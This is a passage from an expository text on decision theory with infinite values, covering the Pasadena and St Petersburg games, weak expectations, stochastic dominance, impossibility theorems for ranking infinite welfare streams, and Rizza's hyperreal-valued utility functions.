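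- It has the weak expectation v if, for every margin of error, the probability that the average of N plays lies within that margin of v tends to 1 as N grows.

A finite strong expectation is the same as an ordinary finite expected value. The Pasadena game has no strong expectation, but it has a weak expectation of log 2 because its payoff X meets two conditions. First, x · Pr(|X| > x) must tend to zero as x grows. The payoff on toss n has size 2ⁿ/n, and from the second toss onwards the chance of a larger one is 1/2ⁿ, so the product at each payoff is 1/n, which tends to zero. Second, if we replace every payoff larger in size than x with zero, the expected value of what remains must tend to log 2. Raising x restores the payoffs in order of size, which in this game is also the tossing order, so the total does tend to log 2. Long-run averages thus give a reason to prefer one order of summation.

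This method values each gamble separately, so it doesn't need to compare them state by state. Altadena is worth about 1.69, Pasadena about 0.69, and getting nothing is worth 0, whichever coins the games use. However, the St Petersburg and Petrograd games both have an infinite weak expectation, so the method can't distinguish them. Some gambles have no weak expectation. In the symmetric St Petersburg game, the player wins or loses 4 units with probability ¼ each, 8 units with probability ⅛ each, and so on. At each payoff size x, the product x · Pr(|X| > x) is 2, so it doesn't tend to zero, and the average of many plays doesn't settle near any number.

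Easwaran supports his proposal by arguing that someone who plays the Pasadena game often enough will very probably end up behind if she pays slightly more than log 2 per play, and ahead if she pays slightly less. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may still be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. The weaker sense of convergence adds to this worry, because although the average after any given large number of plays is probably close to log 2, someone who plays forever will, with probability 1, see her average move arbitrarily far from log 2 again and again.

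The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms justify using expected values for ordinary bets, including those we make only once, without appealing to repetition. Fine's result shows that no such justification is available for log 2, so a defender of log 2 can't rely on the comparison with ordinary one-time bets.

Games that unfold in stages cause a further problem. Vallentyne accepts weak expectations in general, but Lauwers accepts them only for lotteries with a single stage. To see why stages might matter, suppose the Pasadena player first learns which of these groups her number of tosses belongs to: {1, 3, 2}, {5, 7, 4}, {9, 11, 6} and so on. Within each group she faces an ordinary gamble with a finite expected value. If we replace each of these gambles with a sure payment of its expected value, all the payments are positive, so the order of summation no longer matters. The new game has an ordinary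 expected value of 1.5 log 2, or about 1.04, while the original game has a weak expectation of about 0.69.

Anyone who uses weak expectations must therefore deny that a gamble keeps its value when we replace each of its infinitely many parts with something equally good. Supporters of unbounded utility may accept this result, since they already reject a similar principle because of the St Petersburg gamble. But it means that the price a player should pay before the first stage can differ from what she would get by selling her position at a fair price after it.

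In 2014 Easwaran proposed a broader measure, the principal value, which drops the requirement that large payoffs be improbable enough. It is the limit of the expected value calculated from payoffs up to a given size, positive or negative, as that size grows. The symmetric St Petersburg game then gets the value 0, because matching gains and losses are included together and cancel. But if we add one unit to every payoff, the game pays +5, −3, +9, −7 and so on. Each loss is now smaller than its matching gain and is included first, so the totals keep swinging between values near 0 and near 1. Adding a constant should not change whether a gamble has a value, so Easwaran amended the proposal to use only values that survive such shifts.

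### Stochastic dominance

A more cautious rule ranks a gamble above any gamble it stochastically dominates, without assigning values to either. Gamble X stochastically dominates gamble Y if X is at least as likely as Y to pay x or more for every number x, and more likely for some x. Altadena dominates Pasadena, and Petrograd dominates the St Petersburg gamble, because adding one unit to every payoff raises the chance of reaching some levels and lowers it for none. Only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, so it makes no difference whether the games use the same coin tosses.

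Stochastic dominance doesn't rank the Pasadena gamble against getting nothing, because Pasadena has a higher chance of both a gain and a loss. It also doesn't rank the St Petersburg gamble against the variant that pays 1.8 instead of 2 in the first state. The original is certain to pay at least 2, while the variant has only a 50% chance of doing so.

Christian Tarsney, in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes replacing expected value entirely with stochastic dominance, so that one option is rationally better than another only if it dominates. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave every other comparison undefined, and would use dominance only as a backup when expected values fail. The objection looks strong for ordinary bets, because a coin toss that wins a thousand units on heads and loses one on tails doesn't dominate refusing to play.

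Tarsney replies that we rarely face bets in isolation. Someone who cares about the total value of the world is already very uncertain about that total, and this uncertainty can make accepting a good bet dominate refusing it. Take a fair coin toss that wins 3 or loses 2, and suppose that the rest of the world contributes an independent random amount x with probability density proportional to e^(−|x|/10). For any given total, accepting the bet then gives a higher chance of reaching at least that total than refusing does. The possible loss of 2 no longer prevents dominance, because refusing also carries a risk of low totals. This answers much of Sempere's objection, but with the same background, dominance still doesn't rank the Pasadena game against not playing. The game's chances of huge gains and huge losses shrink much more slowly than the background's as the amounts grow, so playing raises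 the chances of both very high and very low totals.

### Two ways to combine the rules

Relative expectations can separate gambles with infinite values, and weak expectations can deal with sums that depend on order. *Decision Theory Without Finite Standard Expected Value* (Lauwers and Vallentyne, 2015) combines and extends the two. Its central idea is to subtract Y from X state by state, as Colyvan does, and then take the weak expectation of the difference. For example, let G be the St Petersburg gamble, and let Q pay the St Petersburg prize plus the Pasadena payoff from the same tosses. Then Q − G is the Pasadena game, whose weak expectation is log 2, so Q is log 2 units better than G. Neither Colyvan's rule nor weak expectations alone can rank this pair.

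Lauwers and Vallentyne also allow values to be intervals. Suppose we change the signs of the Pasadena payoffs so that the running total of the expected-value series keeps moving back and forth between 0 and 1. This gamble has no weak expectation, but after enough plays its average payoff will very probably be between 0 and 1, or only slightly outside that range. They give it the value [0, 1], so it is better than any sure loss and no better than a sure gain of 1. The symmetric St Petersburg game gets the interval [−∞, ∞], which places no limits on its value.

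Meacham changes the way payoffs are paired. His theory sorts each gamble's payoffs from lowest to highest and compares them at the same percentile. If x(t) and y(t) are the payoffs of X and Y at the point t between 0 and 1, the value of X over Y is

D(X, Y) = ∫₀¹ (x(t) − y(t)) dt

Sorting makes the total difference between the gambles as small as possible, so fewer comparisons require subtracting infinity from infinity. Where the positive and negative differences still both add up to infinity, Meacham uses Easwaran's amended principal values. The five rules give these results:

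| Comparison | Relative expectations | Weak expectations | Stochastic dominance | Lauwers–Vallentyne rule | Meacham's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena over Pasadena, same coin | +1 | +1 | better | +1 | +1 |
| Altadena over Pasadena, different coins | unranked | +1 | better | +1 | +1 |
| Petrograd over St Petersburg, same coin | +1 | unranked | better | +1 | +1 |
| Petrograd over St Petersburg, different coins | unranked | unranked | better | unranked | +1 |
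| Pasadena over nothing | unranked | +0.69 | unranked | +0.69 | +0.69 |

When Petrograd and St Petersburg are played with different coins, the difference between their payoffs has no weak expectation, because large gains and large losses are both too probable. The Lauwers–Vallentyne rule therefore can't rank Petrograd higher on the grounds that it offers the same chances as St Petersburg plus an extra unit.

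### Identical odds, different values

This gap is part of a larger disagreement about whether a gamble's value depends only on the probabilities of its payoffs. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe two tickets that depend on a St Petersburg game and a separate coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first ticket pays double the St Petersburg prize and the second pays nothing. If it lands tails, the tickets swap payoffs. Both tickets have the same chance of each prize, but Vallentyne and Lauwers call them incomparable rather than equally good, because the long-run average of the difference between their payoffs doesn't converge.

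The strongest objection to their rule is that it violates stochastic dominance. If we add a penny to every payoff of the first ticket, that ticket stochastically dominates the second, but the difference between them still has no useful interval, so the rule still treats them as incomparable. Meacham, by contrast, regards it as obvious that two acts with the same probabilities of the same utilities must be either both permissible or both impermissible, a principle he calls Stochastic Equivalence.

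In 2009, however, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that Stochastic Equivalence conflicts with other plausible principles when payoffs are unbounded. To see the conflict, let Z be a St Petersburg ticket, and toss a separate fair coin. On heads, ticket X₁ pays 2 and ticket X₂ pays twice what Z pays. On tails, they swap payoffs. Like Z, X₁ and X₂ each pay 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Now suppose that two gambles are equally good if they have the same probability of each payoff, and that if X and Y are equally good, then X − Y is exactly as good as getting nothing.

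1. X₁ and Z are equally good, so X₁ − Z is as good as nothing.
2. Z and X₂ are equally good, so Z − X₂ is as good as nothing.
3. By transitivity, X₁ − Z and Z − X₂ are equally good, so their difference, X₁ + X₂ − 2Z, is as good as nothing.
4. But one of X₁ and X₂ always pays 2 and the other always pays twice as much as Z. So X₁ + X₂ − 2Z is a sure gain of 2, which is better than nothing.

Three gambles with finite expected values can't be related in this way, because they would all have the same expected value E, and E + E − 2E is 0, not 2. With the St Petersburg prizes, the corresponding calculation is ∞ + ∞ − 2∞, which is undefined, so it doesn't rule out such tickets.

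If we keep the principle about differences, X₁ and X₂ can't both be equal in value to Z, even though all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. A rule that assigns numbers to X₁ − Z and X₂ − Z must make them add up to 2. Vallentyne and Lauwers avoid choosing the numbers by treating the tickets as incomparable. Meacham keeps Stochastic Equivalence, so he must give up the principle about differences. In his theory, X₁ − Z is 2 units better than Z − X₂, so the two can't both be equal in value to getting nothing.

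For someone who will receive only one ticket, Meacham's choice seems better. She will never collect the payoff X₁ − Z, which depends on which prizes of the two tickets occur together. Which prizes occur together can't affect what either ticket gives her. The drawback appears when someone holds several tickets. A person with two copies of Z who considers each exchange separately will see no reason to swap one copy for X₁ or the other for X₂, though making both swaps gains her 2 units for certain. Meacham's rule gives the right answer if she compares her whole holdings, since X₁ + X₂ is 2 units better than 2Z, but she can no longer value the tickets one at a time and add up the results. A later paper, *When No Price Is Right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2022), keeps a linearity assumption to represent preferences by expected utility.

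## Why can no real-valued score rank endless welfare streams fairly?

Bounding utility deals with the St Petersburg gamble, but it doesn't solve the problem of ranking endless utility streams, which arises even if every generation's utility is either 0 or 1. A social welfare function W gives each stream one real number, with W(x) ≥ W(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. It should satisfy finite anonymity to be fair and Pareto to be efficient.

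A score can easily satisfy either condition alone. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the discounted sum x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼x₃ + … satisfies Pareto. A stream's limit inferior, or long-run floor, satisfies finite anonymity. The floor is the highest number such that the stream falls below any lower number only finitely many times. For example, (0, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, …) has a floor of 1. Whether one score can satisfy both depends on how strong a version of Pareto we require and on the set Y of utility levels that a generation can have.

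### Small changes that add up

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied continuous rankings. In a continuous ranking, if the streams z₁, z₂, z₃, … get closer and closer to x, and each of them is at least as good as y, then x is also at least as good as y. This kind of continuity is unrelated to the Continuity axiom for lotteries.

Continuity depends on what "closer" means, and Diamond considered two meanings. In the first, a sequence of streams approaches x if the utility in each period approaches that of x. Continuity in this sense conflicts with fairness. The streams (1, 0, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, 0, …) and so on are all equally good by finite anonymity. In any given period, all but one of them have utility 0, so they approach (0, 0, 0, …). Continuity then makes the stream of zeros at least as good as (1, 0, 0, 0, …), which contradicts Pareto.

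The second meaning is stricter, because it measures the distance between two streams by their largest difference in any period. The streams above then stay at distance 1 from the stream of zeros, and the argument fails. But if Y is the whole interval from 0 to 1, there is still no complete and continuous ranking that satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. One way to see this is as follows:

1. Let x be a stream in which every fraction from 0 to 1 occurs exactly once, and let y be the same stream with its 0 raised to 1. By Pareto, y ≻ x.
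2. For any n, take the generations in x with utilities 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n, and raise each of them by 1/n. Call the result zₙ. It differs from x by at most 1/n in any period.
3. These n generations now have 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. In y, the same generations have 1, 1/n, …, (n−1)/n. These are the same numbers in a different order, so zₙ ~ y by finite anonymity.
4. As n grows, zₙ approaches x. By continuity, x is at least as good as y, which contradicts step 1.

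So under finite anonymity, many gains can be worth exactly as much as one large gain, however tiny each of them is. Continuity doesn't allow this. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, remarked that continuity in this setting is a value judgement as well as a mathematical assumption, and the example supports him. Someone who cares about Pareto and fairness can reasonably look for a discontinuous score instead.

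### The proof of Basu and Mitra

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that if Y contains at least two levels, no real-valued function on the set of all streams with levels in Y satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. The proof only needs to cover the levels 0 and 1, because a function that worked for a larger Y would also work for the streams that use only two of its levels.

List the rational numbers strictly between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …, in any order. For every real number r between 0 and 1, define two streams:

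- x(r) has a 1 in period n if qₙ is below r, and a 0 otherwise.
- y(r) is the same as x(r), except that its first 0 is a 1.

For example, if the list begins ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¾, ¼, ⅕, ⅖, then

x(0.3) = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …)

y(0.3) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …)

x(0.45) = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …)

Now suppose that a score W satisfies both conditions.

1. By Pareto, y(r) is better than x(r), so W(x(r)) < W(y(r)). For each r, these two scores are the ends of an interval on the real line.
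2. Take any s greater than r. Every rational below r is also below s, so x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) has one. It also has infinitely many further 1s, because there are infinitely many rationals between r and s.
3. It follows that x(s) is better than y(r). The only 1 in y(r) that x(s) might lack is the extra one. If x(s) does lack it, swap the extra 1 with a 0 from a period in which x(s) has a 1. In the example, swapping the first two entries of y(0.3) gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …). By finite anonymity the swapped stream is as good as y(r), and by Pareto x(s) is better than the swapped stream.
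4. So W(x(r)) < W(y(r)) < W(x(s)) < W(y(s)). The interval for r ends before the interval for s begins, and no two intervals overlap.
5. Every interval contains a rational number, and intervals that don't overlap contain different ones. We can therefore assign a different rational to every real number between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because the rationals are countable and the reals are not.

The proof depends on streams with infinitely many 1s. If we considered only streams of 0s and 1s with finitely many 1s, the number of 1s would be a score that satisfies both conditions. The proof uses finite anonymity only to swap two generations, and it doesn't assume continuity. It also never adds up utilities, so the order of summation is irrelevant.

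### Orderings without a score

The theorem rules out a real-valued score but not a ranking. A ranking can consistently place x(r) ≺ y(r) ≺ x(s) ≺ y(s) whenever r is below s, but it then has more separate gaps than the real line has room for. The same is true of the ranking of pairs of real numbers that compares the first entries and uses the second only to break ties. Every real number a gives a gap between (a, 0) and (a, 1), so this ranking has no real-valued score either. Some theorists therefore look for a score among the nonstandard numbers instead.

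Svensson proved that a complete and transitive ranking satisfying Pareto and finite anonymity does exist for all streams with utilities between 0 and 1. He started from a partial ranking, the Suppes–Sen grading principle, which makes x at least as good as y if we can rearrange finitely many entries of x so that x is at least as high as y in every period. This ranking satisfies both conditions but leaves many pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). After any finite rearrangement, each of these streams still has a 1 in infinitely many periods where the other has a 0. Szpilrajn's lemma then extends the partial ranking to a complete one that keeps all its strict preferences and ties. The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, so the proof doesn't specify how the complete ranking compares the remaining pairs.

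The overtaking criterion, which goes back to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, ranks more pairs than the grading principle and gives an explicit rule for doing so. Stream x is better than stream y if its running total is higher from some time onwards, that is, if there is an N such that

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ for every n > N.

The streams (0, 2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) have running totals 0, 2, 4, 6, … and 1, 2, 3, 4, …. The first is ahead from the third period onwards, so the criterion ranks it higher. The grading principle can't rank this pair, because however the first stream is reordered, its 0 is paired with a 1 and its 2s are paired with 1s. The streams (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) have running totals 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, …. The lead changes in every period, so the criterion ranks neither stream above the other.

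Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no real-valued score can respect the overtaking criterion. The proof above also works for this criterion, without any swapping. The stream y(r) has one more 1 than x(r), so y(r) overtakes x(r). The stream x(s) has infinitely many 1s that y(r) lacks, and lacks at most one that y(r) has, so x(s) overtakes y(r).

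Without a score, even a planner who has a complete ranking can't find the best policy by the usual methods of constrained maximisation, because those methods need a function to maximise. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) note this problem in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*.

### How many generations must gain?

Another response is to weaken Pareto. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) argue that if there are infinitely many generations, a gain to just one of them needn't make society better off. Their Infinite Pareto condition applies only if infinitely many generations gain and none loses.

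This still leaves no score for any Y with at least two levels. We only need to give y(r) infinitely many extra 1s instead of one, in the periods of a sequence of rationals that decreases towards r. For any s above r, only finitely many of these rationals are at least s, so finitely many swaps are still enough to show that x(s) is better. The impossibility also holds when Crespo and colleagues weaken finite anonymity so that rearranging finitely many entries may change a stream's score, but never enough to reverse a Pareto improvement.

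A stronger restriction uses the share of the first n generations who gain. Dubey and colleagues require a stream to count as better if no one loses and, however large n gets, this share keeps returning to some fixed positive level or higher. No real-valued score satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity, even with only two welfare levels. The same holds if the condition applies only when the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to 1.

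The answer changes if the share has to stay above some positive level from some time onwards. Henrik Petri proved in 2019 that a score then exists if Y is finite, but not if Y is infinite. His score is the long-run floor of the running averages:

W(x) = lim inf (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n

With finitely many welfare levels, there is a smallest possible gain. If at least a tenth of the generations gain at least this much, the running average eventually rises by at least a tenth of that smallest gain. With infinitely many levels, the gains can shrink towards zero. Every generation is better off in (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) than in (0, 0, 0, 0, …), but the running averages of both streams tend to 0. By Petri's theorem, no other score can do better.

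In *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021) show that requiring almost everyone to gain still does not allow infinitely many levels. Their condition applies only if no one loses and the share of generations who gain tends to 1. For example, it covers a change that benefits every generation except those numbered by factorials (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on). A score that satisfies this condition and finite anonymity exists if and only if Y is finite.

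A score can exist for some infinite sets Y of utility levels if it only has to rise when every generation gains, a condition called Weak Pareto. In 2007 Basu and Mitra pointed out that if Y is the set of natural numbers, the utility of the worst-off generation is a suitable score. They also showed that no score works if Y contains the whole interval from 0 to 1. In 2011 Ram Sewak Dubey and Mitra showed that a score satisfying Weak Pareto and finite anonymity exists if and only if Y has no subset ordered like the integers, meaning a subset with no lowest or highest member and only finitely many members between any two. The natural numbers have no such subset, but the interval from 0 to 1 does, for example …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, ….

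*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) shows that strengthening Weak Pareto slightly does not change this boundary. The stronger condition requires the score to rise whenever no one loses and all but finitely many generations gain. If the welfare levels are the natural numbers, a score can meet this condition. But no score can exist if it must rise even when the generations that miss out on the gain are those numbered 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on (the factorials), although these make up a vanishing share of the total.

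The table lists the results for scores that also satisfy finite anonymity. In every row, no generation loses, and Y has at least two levels.

| Who must gain for the stream to be better | Sets Y for which a score exists | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generation | None | Basu and Mitra |
| Infinitely many generations | None | Crespo and colleagues |
| A share that keeps returning to some positive level | None | Dubey and colleagues, 2020 |
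| A share that stays above some positive level | Exactly the finite sets | Petri |
| A share that tends to 1 | Exactly the finite sets | Dubey and colleagues, 2021 |
| All but finitely many generations | Exactly the sets with no subset ordered like the integers | Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026 |
| Every generation | Exactly the sets with no subset ordered like the integers | Dubey and Mitra |

If the score has to rise only when every generation gains by at least the same fixed amount, the long-run floor is a suitable score for any bounded Y, including the interval from 0 to 1. It is also continuous in Diamond's second sense, because if no utility changes by more than a given amount, neither does the floor.

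### What the surviving scores ignore

Dubey and Laguzzi's score counts the generations at each welfare level, starting from the lowest. If the levels are 1, 2, 3, …, the stream with fewer generations at level 1 is better. If both streams have the same finite number at level 1, the one with fewer at level 2 is better, and so on. So (1, 3, 3, 3, …) is better than (1, 2, 2, 2, …), while a score based only on the worst-off generation makes them equal.

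A real-valued score can represent this ranking because the comparison stops at the first level that both streams reach infinitely often. A countable list of markers is enough to separate any two streams that the ranking orders differently. Separating Basu and Mitra's streams would require a different marker for every real number r.

The score also has two properties that economists often want. Rearranging the generations doesn't change it, even if infinitely many of them move, and removing a first period that two streams share doesn't affect their ranking. The second property, called stationarity, prevents a planner from changing her mind merely because time has passed. But the score leaves out a great deal of welfare. The streams (1, 9, 1, 9, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) get the same score because both have infinitely many generations at level 1, even though half of all generations are eight units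 better off in the first stream.

When utilities range over the interval from 0 to 1, Weak Pareto and finite anonymity rule out a score. In 2021 Geir Asheim, Kuntal Banerjee and Mitra considered a much weaker condition, restricted dominance, which requires only that (b, b, b, …) be better than (a, b, b, …) if a is below b. They conjectured that no score could satisfy restricted dominance, finite anonymity and stationarity and never fall when utilities rise. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026) refute the conjecture in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* by constructing such a score. They list the rationals between 0 and 1, starting with ½, ⅓ and ⅔, and count how many generations fall below each. The stream with fewer generations below ½ is better. If the streams tie, the one with fewer below ⅓ is better, and so on through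 the list.

This score satisfies all the conditions and is unchanged by infinite rearrangements, but it would be a poor guide to policy. Every generation is better off in (1, ½, ⅓, …) than in (½, ⅓, ¼, …), yet the score ranks the two streams equally because both have infinitely many generations below every threshold. It also ranks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) above (0.49, 1, 1, 1, …). The first generation's loss of 0.01 outweighs a gain of 0.5 for everyone after it only because ½ comes first in the list of thresholds.

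Fairness can also mean giving priority to the worse off, and this changes which sets Y of possible utilities allow a real-valued score. Strong Equity applies when two streams differ only for two generations and the same generation is the worse off of the two in both streams. The stream that is better for that generation is then better overall. For example, moving two generations from utilities of 1 and 10 to 2 and 3 is an improvement. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) prove, without assuming Pareto or finite anonymity, that a real-valued score satisfying Strong Equity exists if and only if Y is countable. Such a score exists if utilities can be any rational number between 0 and 1, but not if they can be any real number in that range.

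## Does the impossibility disappear when nonstandard numbers are used?

Basu and Mitra said their proof shows that one "runs out of real numbers". The economist Tjalling Koopmans had already complained in 1960 that the real numbers don't have enough room to label every level of satisfaction that an endless future can produce. Rizza quotes both remarks and takes them as a reason to use more numbers. He applies the hyperreals to two impossibility results, one about the value of information and one about utility streams, and in both cases finds the function that had been proved impossible.

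### Building the hyperreal numbers

One way to build the hyperreals starts from infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence (3, 3, 3, …) represents the ordinary number 3, and (1, 2, 3, …) represents an infinite number, which we call ω. We add and multiply entry by entry, so ω + 1 is (2, 3, 4, …) and 2ω is (2, 4, 6, …).

We also need to know when one sequence is greater than another. From the fourth position onwards, ω is ahead of 3, so it seems right to say that ω is greater. But (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 0, 1, 0, …) are each ahead in infinitely many positions. A free ultrafilter settles all such cases. It is a collection of sets of positions, which we call large, with four properties:

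- No finite set is large.
- If two sets are large, so is their overlap.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- For any set of positions, either that set or the set of all other positions is large, but not both.

Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if they agree on a large set of positions, and one number is greater than another if its entries are greater on a large set. By the first and last properties, every set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. Changing finitely many entries of a sequence therefore does not change the number it represents, and ω is greater than every real number. Its reciprocal (1, ½, ⅓, …) is an infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

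The number (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equals 1 if the set of even positions is large, and 0 if the set of odd positions is large. The four properties allow either. The proof that free ultrafilters exist uses the axiom of choice and doesn't produce an example, so we can't use it to determine which set is large.

### Transfer, internal sets and hyperfinite sums

The new numbers are useful because of the transfer principle. If every "for all" and "there is" in a statement ranges over a definite set, such as the natural numbers ℕ or the real numbers ℝ, then the statement is true if and only if it is true of the nonstandard counterparts of those sets, ∗ℕ and ∗ℝ. For example, every natural number is even or odd, so every member of ∗ℕ is even or odd, including ω. Every natural number except 1 has a natural number just before it, so ω − 1 is also in ∗ℕ.

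For statements about sets, the transfer principle covers only *internal* sets. In the construction above, an internal set comes from a sequence of ordinary sets A₁, A₂, A₃, …, and a number (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) belongs to it if xₙ is in Aₙ for a large set of positions n. For example, the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … give the internal set {1, 2, …, ω}, which has a smallest and a largest member. Sets that don't arise in this way are *external*. Every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member, so every non-empty internal subset of ∗ℕ has one too. The set of infinite numbers in ∗ℕ is external because it has no smallest member (if H is infinite, so is H − 1). As a part of ∗ℕ, ℕ is also external, because it has an upper bound, ω, but no largest member.

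Functions are also either internal or external. For example, the squaring function on ∗ℕ is internal, while the function that maps every finite number to 0 and every infinite number to 1 is external.

The set {1, 2, …, ω} is *hyperfinite*. It has infinitely many members, but by transfer it shares many properties of finite sets, and we can add up numbers over it. For a utility stream x, let T(n) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ be the running total after n periods. T is an ordinary function on ℕ, so it has a nonstandard extension that also gives a value T(H) for any infinite H. This value is the hyperfinite sum of the stream up to period H. If H = ω, it is just the hyperreal number that the sequence of running totals represents:

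- (1, 1, 1, 1, …) has running totals 1, 2, 3, 4, …, so its sum is ω.
- (2, 2, 2, 2, …) has running totals 2, 4, 6, 8, …, so its sum is 2ω.
- (0, 1, 1, 1, …) has running totals 0, 1, 2, 3, …, so its sum is ω − 1.

In the extended reals, all three sums are +∞.

### When more information is always better

Rizza's first case comes from Dubra and Echenique's *Monotone Preferences over Information* (2001). They represent a person's information as a partition, which divides the possible states of the world into groups. The person knows which group the true state belongs to but can't distinguish the states within it. One partition is finer than another if it splits some of the other's groups and merges none. Dubra and Echenique assume that the person always prefers a finer partition, and prove that if there are uncountably many states, no real-valued utility function can represent such preferences.

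An example with thermometers shows why. Suppose the state is a temperature between 0 and 1. For each number r between 0 and 1, thermometer P(r) gives exact readings below r, and otherwise shows only that the temperature is at least r. Thermometer Q(r) does the same but also shows when the temperature is exactly r. Q(r) is finer than P(r), so it has a higher utility. If s is greater than r, then P(s) has a higher utility than Q(r), because it also gives exact readings between r and s. The utilities of P(r) and Q(r) are therefore the ends of an interval for each r, and no two of these intervals overlap. As with Basu and Mitra's streams, there are uncountably many of these intervals, but the real line can contain only countably many that don't overlap.

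Dubra and Echenique concluded that utility theory is unlikely to be useful for analysing the value of information. Rizza replies that nothing about information requires its utility to be a real number. His Theorem 4.1 states that every complete and transitive ranking, of any set of options, has a utility function with values in ∗ℕ. The proof works through finite subsets:

1. We can number any finite set of options correctly with ordinary natural numbers. The worst option gets 1, the next worst gets 2, and so on, and options that tie share a number.
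2. One function can do this for several finite sets at once. We put the sets together into a larger finite set and number that.
3. Now treat "u numbers the set F correctly" as a separate condition on u for each finite set F. By step 2, some ordinary function satisfies any finite number of these conditions. Rizza works in a nonstandard universe called an enlargement, in which a single internal object then satisfies all of them.
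4. This object is a function with values in ∗ℕ. Any two options form a finite set, so the function puts them in the right order.

Suppose the options are the fractions from 0 to 1, and higher is better. If we number only 0 and 1, their utilities are 1 and 2. Adding ½ raises the utility of the top option to 3, and each further fraction raises it again. A function that numbers all the fractions must have infinitely many utilities between the lowest and the highest, so the highest is an infinite number.

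Rizza describes these utility functions as bounded, but this means only that some member of ∗ℕ, possibly infinite, is above all their values. Such a bound does not rule out a St Petersburg gamble. He also stresses that every ranking has uncountably many such functions, because multiplying one by any infinite H gives another. But these functions all put the options in the same order, so having many of them adds no information about the preferences.

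The theorem doesn't provide one set of numbers large enough for every set of options. There are only as many hyperreals built from ordinary sequences as there are real numbers, and some rankings have more levels than that. Rizza therefore builds his universe with the more general compactness theorem of logic, and notes that larger sets of options may need larger universes. Heinz Skala and Louis Narens had earlier proved similar theorems with nonstandard real numbers, and Rizza shows that the nonstandard natural numbers are enough.

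This answers Dubra and Echenique's mathematical point but only part of their practical one. Rizza's utilities only rank the options. They don't measure how much a better thermometer is worth, or determine whether a small chance of getting one is better than a worse thermometer for certain. The usual theory does both by valuing information according to how much it improves a person's decisions, so information that wouldn't change any decision is worth nothing. Anyone who values information this way violates Dubra and Echenique's assumption even if there are only two possible states, so their theorem doesn't apply to her and she can keep real-valued utilities.

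### Adding up to an infinite period

Theorem 4.1 also gives a utility function in ∗ℕ for Svensson's complete ranking of utility streams, which satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. But Rizza grants that this may seem unsatisfactory, because it doesn't show whether we can add up the utilities of infinitely many generations as we would for finitely many. His second method adds them by picking any infinite number H in ∗ℕ and scoring each stream by its hyperfinite sum T(H).

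Lemma 6.1 states that this score satisfies finite anonymity:

1. Suppose we turn stream x into stream y by rearranging finitely many entries. Then there is an ordinary number m such that every entry after period m stays where it is.
2. For every natural number n above m, the first n entries of x are the same numbers as the first n entries of y, perhaps in a different order. So the running totals of x and y after n periods are equal.
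3. By transfer, the running totals are equal for every member of ∗ℕ above m.
4. H is infinite, so it is above m. The two streams therefore have the same score.

Lemma 6.2 states that the score satisfies Pareto:

1. Suppose x is at least as high as y in every period and higher in period k.
2. For every natural number n from k upwards, the running total of x after n periods is greater than that of y.
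3. By transfer, this is true for every member of ∗ℕ from k upwards, including H. So x has the higher score.

For example, (5, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 5, 1, 1, …) both score H + 4, and (5, 2, 1, 1, …) scores H + 5. Each infinite H gives a score of this kind, and there are uncountably many such H, so uncountably many hyperreal-valued scores satisfy both conditions (Rizza's Theorem 6.3).

Basu and Mitra's argument fails for these scores only at its last step. For every real number r between 0 and 1, they use a pair of streams x(r) and y(r), where y(r) has one extra 1. The hyperreal scores of each pair are the ends of an interval of length 1, and the intervals still don't overlap. But all these scores are infinite, so none of the intervals contains an ordinary rational number. We therefore can't assign each interval its own rational, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

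In a footnote, Rizza claims that his scores also satisfy a third condition, Hammond equity for the future. As he states it, a stream is better if the first generation loses and every later generation gains. His scores don't always satisfy this condition. Every generation after the first is better off in (0, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …) than in (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but the running total of (0, ¼, ⅛, 1/16, …) never exceeds ½. By transfer, its score doesn't either, so it scores lower than (1, 0, 0, 0, …), which scores 1. The claim is correct if every later generation gains at least some fixed positive amount, because H − 1 such gains outweigh any finite loss.

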